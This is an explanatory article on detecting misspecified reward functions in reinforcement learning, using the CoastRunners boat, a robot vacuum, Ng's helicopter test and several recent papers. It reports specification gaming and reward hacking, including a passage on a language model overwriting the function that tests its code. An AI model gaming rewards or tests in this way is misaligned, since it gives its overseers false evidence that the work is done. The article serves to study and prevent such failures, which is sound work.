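# Detecting a misspecified reward function from an agent's persistent task failures, and recovering the reward from demonstrations

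## Reward functions, tasks and what repeated failure can show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step, a rule called the reward function gives the agent a number, its reward. The designers choose this rule in the hope that an agent that collects as much reward as it can will also do what they want. Sometimes the agent trains for a long time and keeps failing at its task, and someone has to find out whether the reward function or something else is at fault. If it is the reward function, one remedy is to infer a better one from recordings of people doing the task properly.

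### The decision process

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, at most 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent picks action a in state s. The return of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average:

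U_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

A policy maximises the reward, or is optimal, if no other policy has a higher return.

For example, the intended goal for a robot vacuum cleaner might be a clean living room. The state is the robot's position, its battery level and where the dirt lies. The room holds 10 units of dust, and the robot needs two steps for each unit, one to drive there and one to suck it up. The battery lasts 20 steps, which is short enough for γ to be 1. The robot can't measure whether the room is clean, so the manufacturer gives it one point for every unit of dirt that passes a sensor in the nozzle. This is a proxy reward, which stands in for the intended goal. If there is a large potted plant next to the charging dock, the robot can suck up potting soil at one unit a step without moving. It then gets a return of 20 for spending its whole battery on the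 plant, compared with 10 for cleaning the room.

The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the term "reward hypothesis" for the idea that designers can express goals as reward signals, as when they subtract one point for each step an agent takes in a maze so that the shortest path scores highest. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) divide the designer's job into two steps, deciding what the task is and then writing a reward that conveys it. The vacuum's owners knew what the task was but wrote a reward that didn't convey it.

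A demonstration is a recording of a person or an expert system carrying out the task as intended. For example, the owner might steer the vacuum round the room by remote control. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from demonstrations.

### A task as a yes-or-no check

To say that a reward is wrong, one needs a standard that does not come from the reward. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, treat a task as a map Φ that assigns true to every policy that accomplishes the task and false to every other policy. Their example is reaching a target state with a probability above 90%. For the vacuum, let Φ(π) be true if the policy leaves the living room clean in at least nine runs out of ten. Anyone can check this by looking at the floor, without knowing what the nozzle sensor recorded.

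Zhou and Li then call a reward function r aligned with the task if there are two intervals of returns, S_r for success and F_r for failure, such that

U_r(π) ∈ S_r ⇒ Φ(π) is true, and U_r(π) ∈ F_r ⇒ Φ(π) is false.

S_r must not be empty and must reach up to the highest return any policy can get. F_r, if there is one, must lie wholly below S_r. Policies with returns high enough to fall in S_r succeed, and policies with returns low enough to fall in F_r fail. Policies with returns in between may do either. If no such intervals exist, the reward is misaligned, or misspecified.

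Suppose the manufacturer changes the vacuum's reward to one point per unit of living-room dust and nothing for soil. The return is now 10 minus the average amount of dust left behind. A policy with a return of 9.9 or more leaves at most a tenth of a unit on average. Since dust comes in whole units, the policy leaves the room dirty in no more than one run in ten, so it passes. A policy with a return below 9 must fail, because cleaning the room fully in nine runs out of ten earns at least 9. So S_r runs from 9.9 to 10 and F_r from 0 up to 9, and a policy with a return between these ranges may pass or fail. Under the old nozzle reward there is no S_r, since the policy with the highest return, 20, never cleans the living room.

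Zhou and Li (2024) later tightened this lenient standard in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, requiring every acceptable policy to have a higher return than every unacceptable one. The repaired vacuum reward does not meet the stricter standard. A policy that misses one unit of dust in every second run fails the check even though its return of 9.5 is higher than the 9 earned by a policy that passes, which cleans perfectly nine times in ten and stays on its dock the tenth time. The stricter standard matters because training often stops short of the best policy, and the designers then get whichever imperfect policy the reward ranks higher.

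### What follows from a failure, and from a success

Suppose a policy truly maximises r but fails the check. If r were aligned, the policy's return would lie in S_r because it is the highest possible, and the policy would pass. Therefore r is misspecified. Zhou and Li prove that a reward learned by IRL is misaligned if and only if its optimal policy fails the task. The "only if" half depends on the lenient 2023 definition, which allows S_r to contain only the highest return.

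If the failing policy does not maximise r, its failure does not show that r is misspecified. A half-trained vacuum that gets stuck under the sofa after 4 units of dust fails the check under both the nozzle reward and the repaired one, so we cannot use this failure to tell the two rewards apart. A failing policy with return u shows only that the success interval, if there is one, begins above u. This is of little use unless u is close to the maximum return, which nobody knows for large problems.

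A policy that cleans the room in nine runs out of ten would fail five independent runs in a row about once in 100,000 tries, so five straight failures are strong evidence that the policy fails the check, but they don't show why. Another fifty runs of the same policy would add almost nothing about the cause. Training the policy further or comparing it with one that succeeds might help explain the failures.

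The inference also holds only if the task is possible. If no policy can pass the check, every reward counts as misaligned under the 2023 definition, even a sensible one. The 2024 version avoids this by requiring that at least one acceptable policy exist.

Success is weaker evidence than failure, because a policy can pass a test while doing damage that nobody thought to check for. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) benchmarks systems in which language models write and revise reward functions, and it includes a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itching arm. One trained policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

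A rising success rate can mislead in a similar way, by making a flawed reward look sound. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer. The reward was a score from Robometer, a model that judges video frames of the robot against a written instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward was instead the simulator's own record of task completion, the same starting policy's success rate rose by 13.9 points and its wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On a physical arm, the Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training. Most failed runs make little progress and get low scores, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so training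 replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

### Other causes of persistent failure

A persistent failure is one that continues over many attempts and further training. Its possible causes are a wrong reward, a learner that never found a good policy, an impossible task, and a change in the environment or the goal.

Learner failure is probably the easiest to confuse with a wrong reward, because a reward serves two purposes. Abel and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that it defines the task and also provides the "bread crumbs" that let an agent find its way to a solution. A reward can define the task perfectly but guide the agent badly. For example, a reward of one point for finishing a task and zero otherwise is hard to game, but an agent that never finishes by chance never receives the point. In one run described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative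 Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot that had to press a button, and the same learning algorithm trained on each for a million steps. The best reward led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. The 0% result alone is not enough to tell whether that reward described the wrong task or described the right one in a form that the algorithm could not learn from in a million steps.

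An impossible task produces the same flat success rate. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook on training language models with reinforcement learning, recommends first checking whether the model can reach a solution at all when the success rate stays flat although the reward is above zero. A subtler kind of impossibility occurs when good policies exist but no reward can single them out. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks fit no reward function that depends only on the current state and action. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. No such reward ranks the four constant-direction policies above all others. A designer who is happy with any one of the four can reward moving left. The limit matters when the reward has to rate all the acceptable policies correctly, as the stricter definition of alignment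 requires.

If the vacuum's owners move the sofa, a policy that was optimal in the old layout may fail in the new one. The reward is still correct, and retraining on it should fix the problem. But Abel and colleagues also show that, for some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable reward while no single reward suits them all, so a change of environment can make a correct reward wrong.

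The goal can also change. The owners get a dog and now need the kitchen cleaned instead, but the robot keeps cleaning the living room perfectly. The success check Φ has changed and r has not, so the reward is now misspecified even though the manufacturer made no mistake. The robot needs a new reward, but IRL would recover the old one from demonstrations given before the dog arrived.

The check itself can also be at fault. Verma describes an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500.

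### Why the signal must come from outside the reward

The vacuum emptying the plant pot has the highest return it could possibly get. By the only measure it receives, nothing is wrong.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove that this limitation is general. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. R(s) is the true reward in state s, the one that expresses what the designers want, and a distortion C_s turns it into the reward the agent observes, C_s(R(s)). In a mirror world, the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the distortion turns a true reward of x into C_s(1 − x). The agent there observes C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))), which is again C_s(R(s)). Because the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to exactly t. If any distortion is possible,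 the worst-case shortfall of every policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. In the vacuum example, this means that nozzle readings cannot show whether the owners want a clean living room or an empty flowerpot.

The theorem is pessimistic because it allows every possible distortion. Everitt and colleagues get better results when they assume either that the reward is trustworthy in some states, such as when the agent is back in the laboratory, or that the agent has richer data to learn from, such as the human behaviour used in IRL. An independent check of success provides this kind of information. Verma reports a case where such a check mattered because the reward rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

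Comparing perceived success with true success helps distinguish some of the causes of failure. *SOLE-R1* (2026) makes this comparison for robots that learn from a video-and-language model's estimates of their progress. High perceived and low true success means that the robot has found a way to score without doing the task, like a racing boat that circled for points and never finished. Most failures were of this kind when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward. Low perceived and low true success means that the model correctly rates the attempts as failures but gives a signal too flat or too noisy to learn from. This was the more common problem with SOLE-R1's own model. However, a weak learner or an impossible task would also produce low values on both measures.

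## A racing boat that scored well and never finished

The best-known case of an agent earning a high return without finishing its task comes from CoastRunners, a computer game in which players race speedboats round a course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress round the course.

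OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so it added CoastRunners to an internal benchmark of racing games and trained an agent with the score as its reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could drive in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

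The task is possible, because people can finish the race, and the learner isn't too weak, because it collected more reward than people do. With those two explanations ruled out, the remaining one is that the reward is wrong. Comparing a human run with the agent's in this way works as a test in other cases where an agent earns a high return without completing the task.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming, also commonly called reward hacking, as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective but misses the outcome its designer wanted. They blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, and point out that such behaviour is a good sign if someone only wants to test how well an algorithm collects points. Language models now do the same in coding tasks. In one task described in *Steering RL Training*, a model can earn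 reward by overwriting the function that tests its code, even though the code fails the real tests.

### Three courses with numbers

A small invented example makes the boat's error easy to calculate. Suppose a boat can circle in the lagoon, race to the finish, or drift with its engine off. Two features, or measured properties of a run, describe each course. The first is the number of targets hit, in tens, and the second is whether the boat finished.

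| Course | Targets hit (tens) | Finished | Return if only targets count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Race | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Drift | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer builds a reward from these features by choosing a weight for each:

return = w₁ × (targets in tens) + w₂ × (finished)

CoastRunners roughly corresponds to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The loop then has the highest return, 1.2, but fails the success check, so the reward is misspecified.

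The same reward correctly ranks racing above drifting, which makes the error hard to spot early in training. An agent that starts out drifting and learns to follow the course earns more points and finishes more often. Its success rate falls only once it discovers the lagoon, while its return keeps rising. A designer who stopped training before then would have no reason to doubt the reward. Krakovna and colleagues warn more generally that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would have missed it and ended up closer to what the designer wanted. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that reward hacking increases as developers scale up reinforcement learning, because they are applying ever stronger optimisers to a wrong reward function.

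The obvious repair is a bonus for finishing. Racing scores more than circling if 1.0 + w₂ is more than 1.2, so the bonus w₂ must be more than 0.2, the value of two targets. The required bonus increases with the time the boat can keep circling. If it has time to hit 24 targets in the lagoon, the bonus must be worth more than 14 targets, and if the game never ends, no fixed bonus for a single finish is large enough.

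### How a small reward for the means defeats a large one for the end

One might expect the problem to go away if the boat could also finish again and again. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that it need not. They analyse an endless task with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- In the common state the true reward is 0. Moving succeeds only with a small probability ε; otherwise the agent remains where it is.
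- In the intermediate state the true reward is −1. Moving always takes the agent on to the goal.
- In the goal state the true reward is a large number M. Whatever the agent does, it then goes back to the common state.

An agent can also stay in the common or the intermediate state for any number of steps. The designers want the highest average reward per step.

Consider an agent that always moves. It spends 1/ε steps on average in the common state, then one step in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Each cycle takes 1/ε + 2 steps and earns M − 1, so the average true reward is

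(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2) = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

For large M, this is the best any policy can do. The worst is −1, which the agent gets by going to the intermediate state and staying there.

Now suppose the designers give the agent a proxy reward that is right everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it pays M/20 instead of −1. This seems a reasonable thing to do, since the agent has to pass through that state to reach the goal. An agent that stays there for ever now averages M/20. An agent that always moves averages

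(M/20 + M) / (1/ε + 2) = 21εM / (20(1 + 2ε))

Staying gives the higher proxy average whenever ε is below 1/19, however large M is. With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a cycle takes 102 steps and the averages are as follows.

| Policy | True average | Proxy average |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 99/102, about 0.97 | 105/102, about 1.03 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

The policy with the highest proxy return is the worst possible policy under the true reward, even though the proxy reward for the goal is 20 times the proxy reward for the intermediate state. The agent gives up the goal's 100 points because collecting them would send it back to the common state for about 100 steps.

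With ε = 1/10, the same proxy does no harm. A cycle takes only 12 steps, and an agent that always moves averages 8.75 under the proxy, compared with 5 for one that stays. So a flawed reward that used to work can start to produce failures if the goal becomes harder to return to, and the designers may well blame the new environment.

Marklund and colleagues name two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. Some states must have high reward but be impossible to visit often. Others must be easy to visit often and have high value, meaning good prospects of later reward, but have a reward well below average. In the example with M = 100 and ε = 1/100, the intermediate state has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 higher than the common state's because the goal is one step away.

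People tend to mix up reward and value when they write reward functions, and in this model a little mixing is enough to mislead the agent. Suppose the value of the common state is set to zero and the proxy is 97% true reward and 3% value. The proxy then gives about 1.9 per step in the intermediate state, while moving on averages only about 1.0. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed positive share of value, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε will drive the agent to the worst possible average of −1. The theorem applies only to this three-state model, and they leave a more general version to future work.

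They do connect the model to the boat, which was rewarded for hitting intermediate targets when it was meant to complete laps. The comparison is loose, because the CoastRunners score had no direct reward for progress round the course, whereas the model's proxy includes the full reward for reaching the goal. If anything, the boat's problem looks harder to fix in light of the model, because adding a reward for finishing may not be enough. They also cite an older example from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination without ever arriving.

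Rewards learned from people can have the same fault. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward inferred from people's choices between short clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stopped at the top of the ladder. A person comparing two clips will naturally pick the one that gets closer to the key, but the learning method assumed that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it, so it assigned a reward to the top rung itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where people compare single steps from the same state and take future prospects fully into account, the standard method with unlimited data recovers the value function and treats it as the reward.

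In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a safe way to give credit for progress. The designer assigns each state s a number g(s), such as the distance the boat has covered along the course, and adds a bonus of γg(s′) − g(s) for going from s to s′. With γ = 1, a boat that drives in a circle loses on the way back what it gained on the way out, and a boat that stays put gets no bonus. Krakovna and colleagues count the boat as a case where a bonus that lacked this form changed which policy was best. With this form, a badly chosen g doesn't change which policy is best, but the designer still has to supply the correct reward, including the value of finishing the race.

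### Whether an agent could notice the error

OpenAI suggested three remedies, all of which use information other than the score, because the error could not be detected from the score alone. People could demonstrate the race, and an agent that imitated them would try to finish because nearly all of them would. People could also rate the agent's runs. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. OpenAI noted that this last approach might fail, because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road doesn't matter much where the stakes are higher.

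Stuart Armstrong, who researches how AI systems should extend human values to new situations, has tested whether an agent can do some of this correction without further help. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he calls the breakdown of concepts behind a reward function "model splintering". In the later experiment, that concept is "a person has been saved".

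Armstrong built a simple game called Humans. Small figures enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them off the right side before they expire. One key makes the front figure drill through an obstacle. Another makes it explode, which clears some obstacles but kills the figure and any others nearby. The true reward is the number of figures saved. A yellow bar at the top of the screen grows with each rescue, and a large yellow frowning face appears after each explosion so that human players know they have made a mistake.

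Without access to the true reward, the agent used recordings of a person playing well, with each rescue labelled, to train a model to recognise rewards from the ten frames before and after each one. The model was almost perfect on recordings it had not trained on. But it had mostly learned to detect the growing yellow bar rather than the departing figure, which made no difference while the two always occurred together. The frowning face covered the bar in yellow and produced a stronger response than a real rescue did. When the agent trained to maximise the learned reward, it blew up every figure it could.

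To look for errors, the agent compared the moments that earned high reward under its own policy with the rewarded moments in the human recordings. It trained a classifier on about 400 images of each kind from each of two sets of levels, 0–9 and 10–19. The classifier learned to tell the agent's moments from the human ones in its first pass through the data, but took longer to learn to tell the two sets of levels apart. So the agent's way of scoring differed from the person's more than the two sets of levels differed from each other.

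Armstrong notes that this does not prove the reward wrong, since the agent might have found a new way of earning true reward. The agent could ask a person at this point. Armstrong instead had it learn a second reward, assuming the first was mistaken. The training data for the second reward also included the agent's own high-scoring moments, labeled as examples of low reward. A new agent trained on the second reward pressed the drill key constantly and saved nearly everyone. The classifier could not easily tell the new agent's high-scoring moments from the human ones.

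The agent then had two candidate rewards, the original and the corrected one, and had to decide how far to trust each. It played nearly optimally when it maximised the worse of the two, either at each step or over a whole game. Averaging them was riskier. The agent did almost as well when the corrected reward had twice the weight of the original. Training became unstable when the weights were equal, because one reward favoured saving everyone and the other favoured killing everyone. The result was disastrous when the original reward had twice the weight of the corrected one.

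The correction fixed the behaviour and taught the reward model that explosions were bad, but the model still identified rescues by the bar. A reader who reran Armstrong's code found this by testing the models from before and after the correction on altered images. When the bar grew but nobody left the screen, the score was 0.578 before the correction and 0.597 after it. When a figure left but the bar stayed still, the score remained near zero. More examples of bad behaviour did not help. The reader attributes this to the bar always moving in real play when someone is saved, which means no recording can separate the two. It did help to add as few as 40 redrawn images in which a figure left and the bar stayed still, labelled as rewards. The score for the bar alone then fell from 0.516 to 0.191. This fix requires someone to know already that the bar is the problem in order to draw the images.

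Unlike the boat's agent, which had no knowledge of what a race is for, a language model can draw on general knowledge of what people probably meant. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) tests this with written scoring instructions that contain a loophole. Models exploited the loophole in 50–70% of cases across creative writing and coding tasks. The procedure then had them rewrite the instructions to remove the loophole and answer again, which reduced exploitation by more than 90%.

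Armstrong's check would probably have a harder time with the boat than with the exploding figures. It needs recordings of people earning real rewards, and OpenAI's agent had only the score. Even with recordings of human races, comparing single scoring moments might show only that the lagoon was unfamiliar, because its targets were real and worth as many points as those on the course. Detecting that the boat never finished requires looking at a whole run.

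In *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong argues that it is useful for an agent to recognise an unfamiliar situation even if all it does next is stop or call in a person. That might have been enough in CoastRunners. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback could have kept the boat from going round in circles.

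## The Stanford helicopter test: is the reward at fault, or the learner?

In the racing boat example, comparing the agent's score with human players' scores was enough to locate the fault. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist whose group at Stanford University built self-flying helicopters, taught students a general version of this comparison.

Ng's lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning* give a hypothetical example in which engineers build a helicopter simulator and choose a cost function, such as the squared distance between the helicopter and its intended position. They then run a reinforcement learning algorithm in the simulator to find the controller with the lowest cost. On the real helicopter, this controller flies much worse than a human pilot. The engineers could improve the simulator, change the cost function or change the algorithm, and any of these could take years. In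 the transcript of Stanford University's *MachineLearning Lecture11*, Ng warns that someone could spend six years and a PhD thesis on a better simulator when the problem lay elsewhere.

If the simulator is accurate, the algorithm finds the lowest cost, and the lowest cost means good flight, then the controller must fly well. It flies badly, so at least one of these assumptions is false. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and in terms of reward Ng's test for finding the false assumption runs as follows:

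1. Fly the controller in the simulator. If it flies well there but badly in reality, the simulator is at fault.
2. Otherwise, ask a good human pilot to fly, and use the same reward function to calculate the return of the pilot's flight, R(human), and of the agent's flight, R(agent).
3. If R(human) > R(agent), the learner is at fault. A flight with a higher return exists and the algorithm did not find it.
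4. If R(human) ≤ R(agent), the reward is at fault. The agent's flight is worse, but its return is at least as high.

It makes sense to check the simulator first. When a student asked what had turned out to be wrong with the helicopter, Ng replied that the problem changed all the time but was "quite often" the simulator. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues report that an earlier controller had flown their Yamaha helicopter in simulation but not in reality. The same check can show that the environment has changed. If the robot vacuum cleans the room again once the sofa is back in its old place, the new layout explains the failure.

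*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) calls the comparison of returns the Optimization Verification test. It works for any program that searches for the output with the highest score, such as a speech recogniser that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots".

### The boat and a small grid

In the three-course example, the human player races and the agent either loops or drifts. The test gives these results:

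| Agent's course | Reward | R(human) | R(agent) | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Targets only | 1.0 | 1.2 | Reward |
| Drift | Targets only | 1.0 | 0 | Learner |
| Loop | Targets, plus 0.5 for finishing | 1.5 | 1.2 | Learner |

The drifting boat has the same misspecified reward as the boat in the top row, yet the test points to the learner. The learner is indeed at fault, since the boat is not collecting the available points. But once the designers fix the learner, the boat will find the lagoon, and they will have to run the test again. A result of "learner" therefore shows that the reward ranks this one pair of runs correctly, but not that the reward is well specified.

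The test can separate two failures that look identical. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, trained an agent on a grid of 25 cells. The goal is eight steps from the start and pays 10, while a pit only four steps away ends the run. Each step before the last costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Jueng replaced the usual penalty for the pit with a reward of 5, and the agent ended in the pit in all ten training runs. With a pit reward of 20, it again ended there in all ten. The discounted returns are:

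- Walking to the goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38
- Walking to the pit when it pays 5: 5 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.00
- Walking to the pit when it pays 20: 20 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 16.86

With a pit reward of 5, the agent misses a better return because it falls into the pit so early and so often that it rarely learns what the goal is worth. With a pit reward of 20, the pit is the best place to go under the reward as written. The best choice switches from the goal to the pit at 7.774. Jueng admits to first mistaking the lower-reward case for reward hacking.

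On a grid this small, a computer can calculate the best policy exactly and compare the agent with it. Nobody can do that for a helicopter, so Ng compares the agent with the pilot instead. The grid also shows that even when the learner is at fault, changing the reward may still be the easiest fix. Restoring the penalty for the pit would not change the best policy, but it would remove the incentive that keeps the agent from finding it.

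### Why more failures don't help

Bayes' rule shows why someone has to look at the return. Suppose that before testing, the designers give a probability of 0.6 that all is well, 0.1 that the reward is wrong, 0.2 that the learner is stuck and 0.1 that the environment has changed. The agent succeeds in 90% of attempts if all is well and in 10% otherwise. It then fails five times in a row.

The rule is to multiply each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that cause, then divide by the total so the results add up to 1. For a wrong reward, the product is 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.059. It is 0.118 for a stuck learner, 0.059 for a changed environment, and 0.6 × 0.1⁵ = 0.000006 if nothing is wrong.

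Now suppose the designers also find that the agent's return is at least as high as that of a person who completes the task. Say the probability of this finding is 0.9 if the reward is wrong and 0.05 if the learner is stuck or the environment has changed.

| Cause | Before testing | After five failures | After also seeing a high return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All well | 0.6 | 0.00003 | about 0 |
| Wrong reward | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.857 |
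| Learner stuck | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| Changed environment | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.048 |

Five failures almost rule out the possibility that nothing is wrong, but they leave the other three causes in the same 1:2:1 ratio. Even fifty failures would not change that ratio, because each failure multiplies the weights of all three by 0.9. The high return separates them, since it is 18 times as likely under a wrong reward as under either alternative. A low return would have cut the probability of a wrong reward to about 0.03. That figure is too low, because the calculation allows only one cause at a time, and the drifting boat has both a stuck learner and a wrong reward.

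The prior probabilities should depend on the field. Helicopter engineers have reason to suspect the simulator. For language models, Verma's handbook *What Broke & Why* lists six usual causes of a failed training run, including the data, the reward and the software settings. The learning algorithm is not on the list, and Verma considers the reward the most under-suspected of the six. Someone who therefore swapped the prior for a wrong reward with the prior for a stuck learner would give a wrong reward a probability of 0.5 after five failures and 0.95 after the high return.

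Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, built an automatic version of the high-return check. A language model writes reward functions for grid tasks, such as fetching a key to open a door, and an agent trains briefly on each. If the agent's mean reward is above 0.5 but it succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program flags the reward to the language model as possibly faulty. One function that fits this rule gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect this reward and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

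But when Wang and colleagues switched the rule off on another task, average success over three training runs rose from 71% to 100%. They suspect that false alarms had made the language model rewrite rewards that were working. After brief training, an agent that collects bonuses while learning the task can look just like one that exploits them. In the example above, if a high return had a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.05 under the other causes, the probability of a wrong reward after the check would be 0.5, so the check would do little to identify the cause. Ng's comparison is probably less prone to false alarms than a fixed cutoff, because a partly trained agent seldom outscores a person who finishes the task.

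### Where a single comparison goes wrong

The test assumes that the human flew better than the learner, and someone has to judge that without using the reward. Ng, Kim and colleagues found that their learned controller held the Yamaha helicopter steadier than a pilot whom Yamaha had trained and licensed. The controller's smaller errors would have earned it a higher return, so anyone who assumed the pilot flew better would have wrongly concluded that the reward was faulty.

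Ng notes that the human run only has to be better than the agent's, not the best possible. Such a comparison can show that the reward ranks two runs wrongly, but not that the policy that maximises it would fail. Under the repaired vacuum reward, for example, a person who skips one day in ten passes the success check with a return of 9, while an agent that fails the check earns 9.5. The reward is at fault by Ng's test, although an agent that maximised it would clean the room every time. If the agent were instead compared with a person who never skips a day, and so earns 10, the learner would be at fault by the same test.

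Comparing a single pair of trajectories can still expose a bad mistake with almost no work, because nobody has to train an agent. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tests published reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions described in enough detail to calculate, seven gave the crashing car the higher return. The other two passed, but the paper calls this test only a sanity check.

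How much a pair of one success and one failure reveals depends on the failure. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, the reward model Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only about 54% of the time, little better than chance. The 85% figure came mostly from failures in which the robot made almost no progress.

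Their analysis also shows that a failure can become more common during training even if successes score higher. This happens when its average score is above that of the runs it can replace, as with the wrong drawer. Before training on a second task, stacking a cube, Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict in which of three arrangements of the objects a failure would become more common. The share of runs in which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. Comparing two kinds of failure may therefore be the most useful comparison, and Ng's test never makes it.

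### Scoring a whole ranking

Ng's own advice is to repeat the test on many errors and count how often each side is at fault. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of many pairs into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs, the reward function ranks the same runs by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

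coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

This formula is Kendall's tau-b. P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

In their example, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, while a sensible person would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Because all pairs count equally, the coefficient can be fairly high even when one disagreement would lead to deaths.

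For the boat, suppose a person ranks racing first and the loop and drifting equal, since neither finishes. When only targets count, the reward correctly ranks racing above drifting but wrongly ranks the loop above racing, so the coefficient is 0. A finishing bonus of 0.1 leaves it at 0, because the loop still scores higher than racing. With a bonus of 0.5, the reward ranks racing above both, and the coefficient rises to 2/√(2 × 3) ≈ 0.82. It is below 1 only because the reward still ranks the loop above drifting.

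A useful measure should not change when a designer rewrites the reward in a way that makes no difference to the task. Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the coefficient the same in tasks that never end. So does the safe progress bonus γg(s′) − g(s), if the two runs in each pair begin from the same starting conditions. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses add up to

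(γg(s₁) − g(s₀)) + γ(γg(s₂) − g(s₁)) + … = −g(s₀)

When the bonus is summed over a run, everything cancels except the value of g at the start. Two runs from the same state therefore lose the same amount and keep their order, but runs from different states can switch order. If one run has a return of 10 and starts where g is 5, and another has a return of 8 and starts where g is 0, the bonus changes the returns to 5 and 8. The pilot and the agent in Ng's test should therefore begin from the same position.

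Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was a small grid game in which an agent has to stay fed but can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and then chose the better of two reward functions, four times under each condition. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they had only the reward functions and the ranked runs, 93% when they also had the coefficient, and 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. The paper reports an overall improvement of 41%. Average workload on a seven-point questionnaire fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the plot, which the paper describes as a 1.5-fold reduction, and 82% of participants preferred having the coefficient.

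The conditions were favourable. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, so it contained no human error. The time savings do not account for the work of ranking the runs. Participants also chose between finished rewards rather than writing one.

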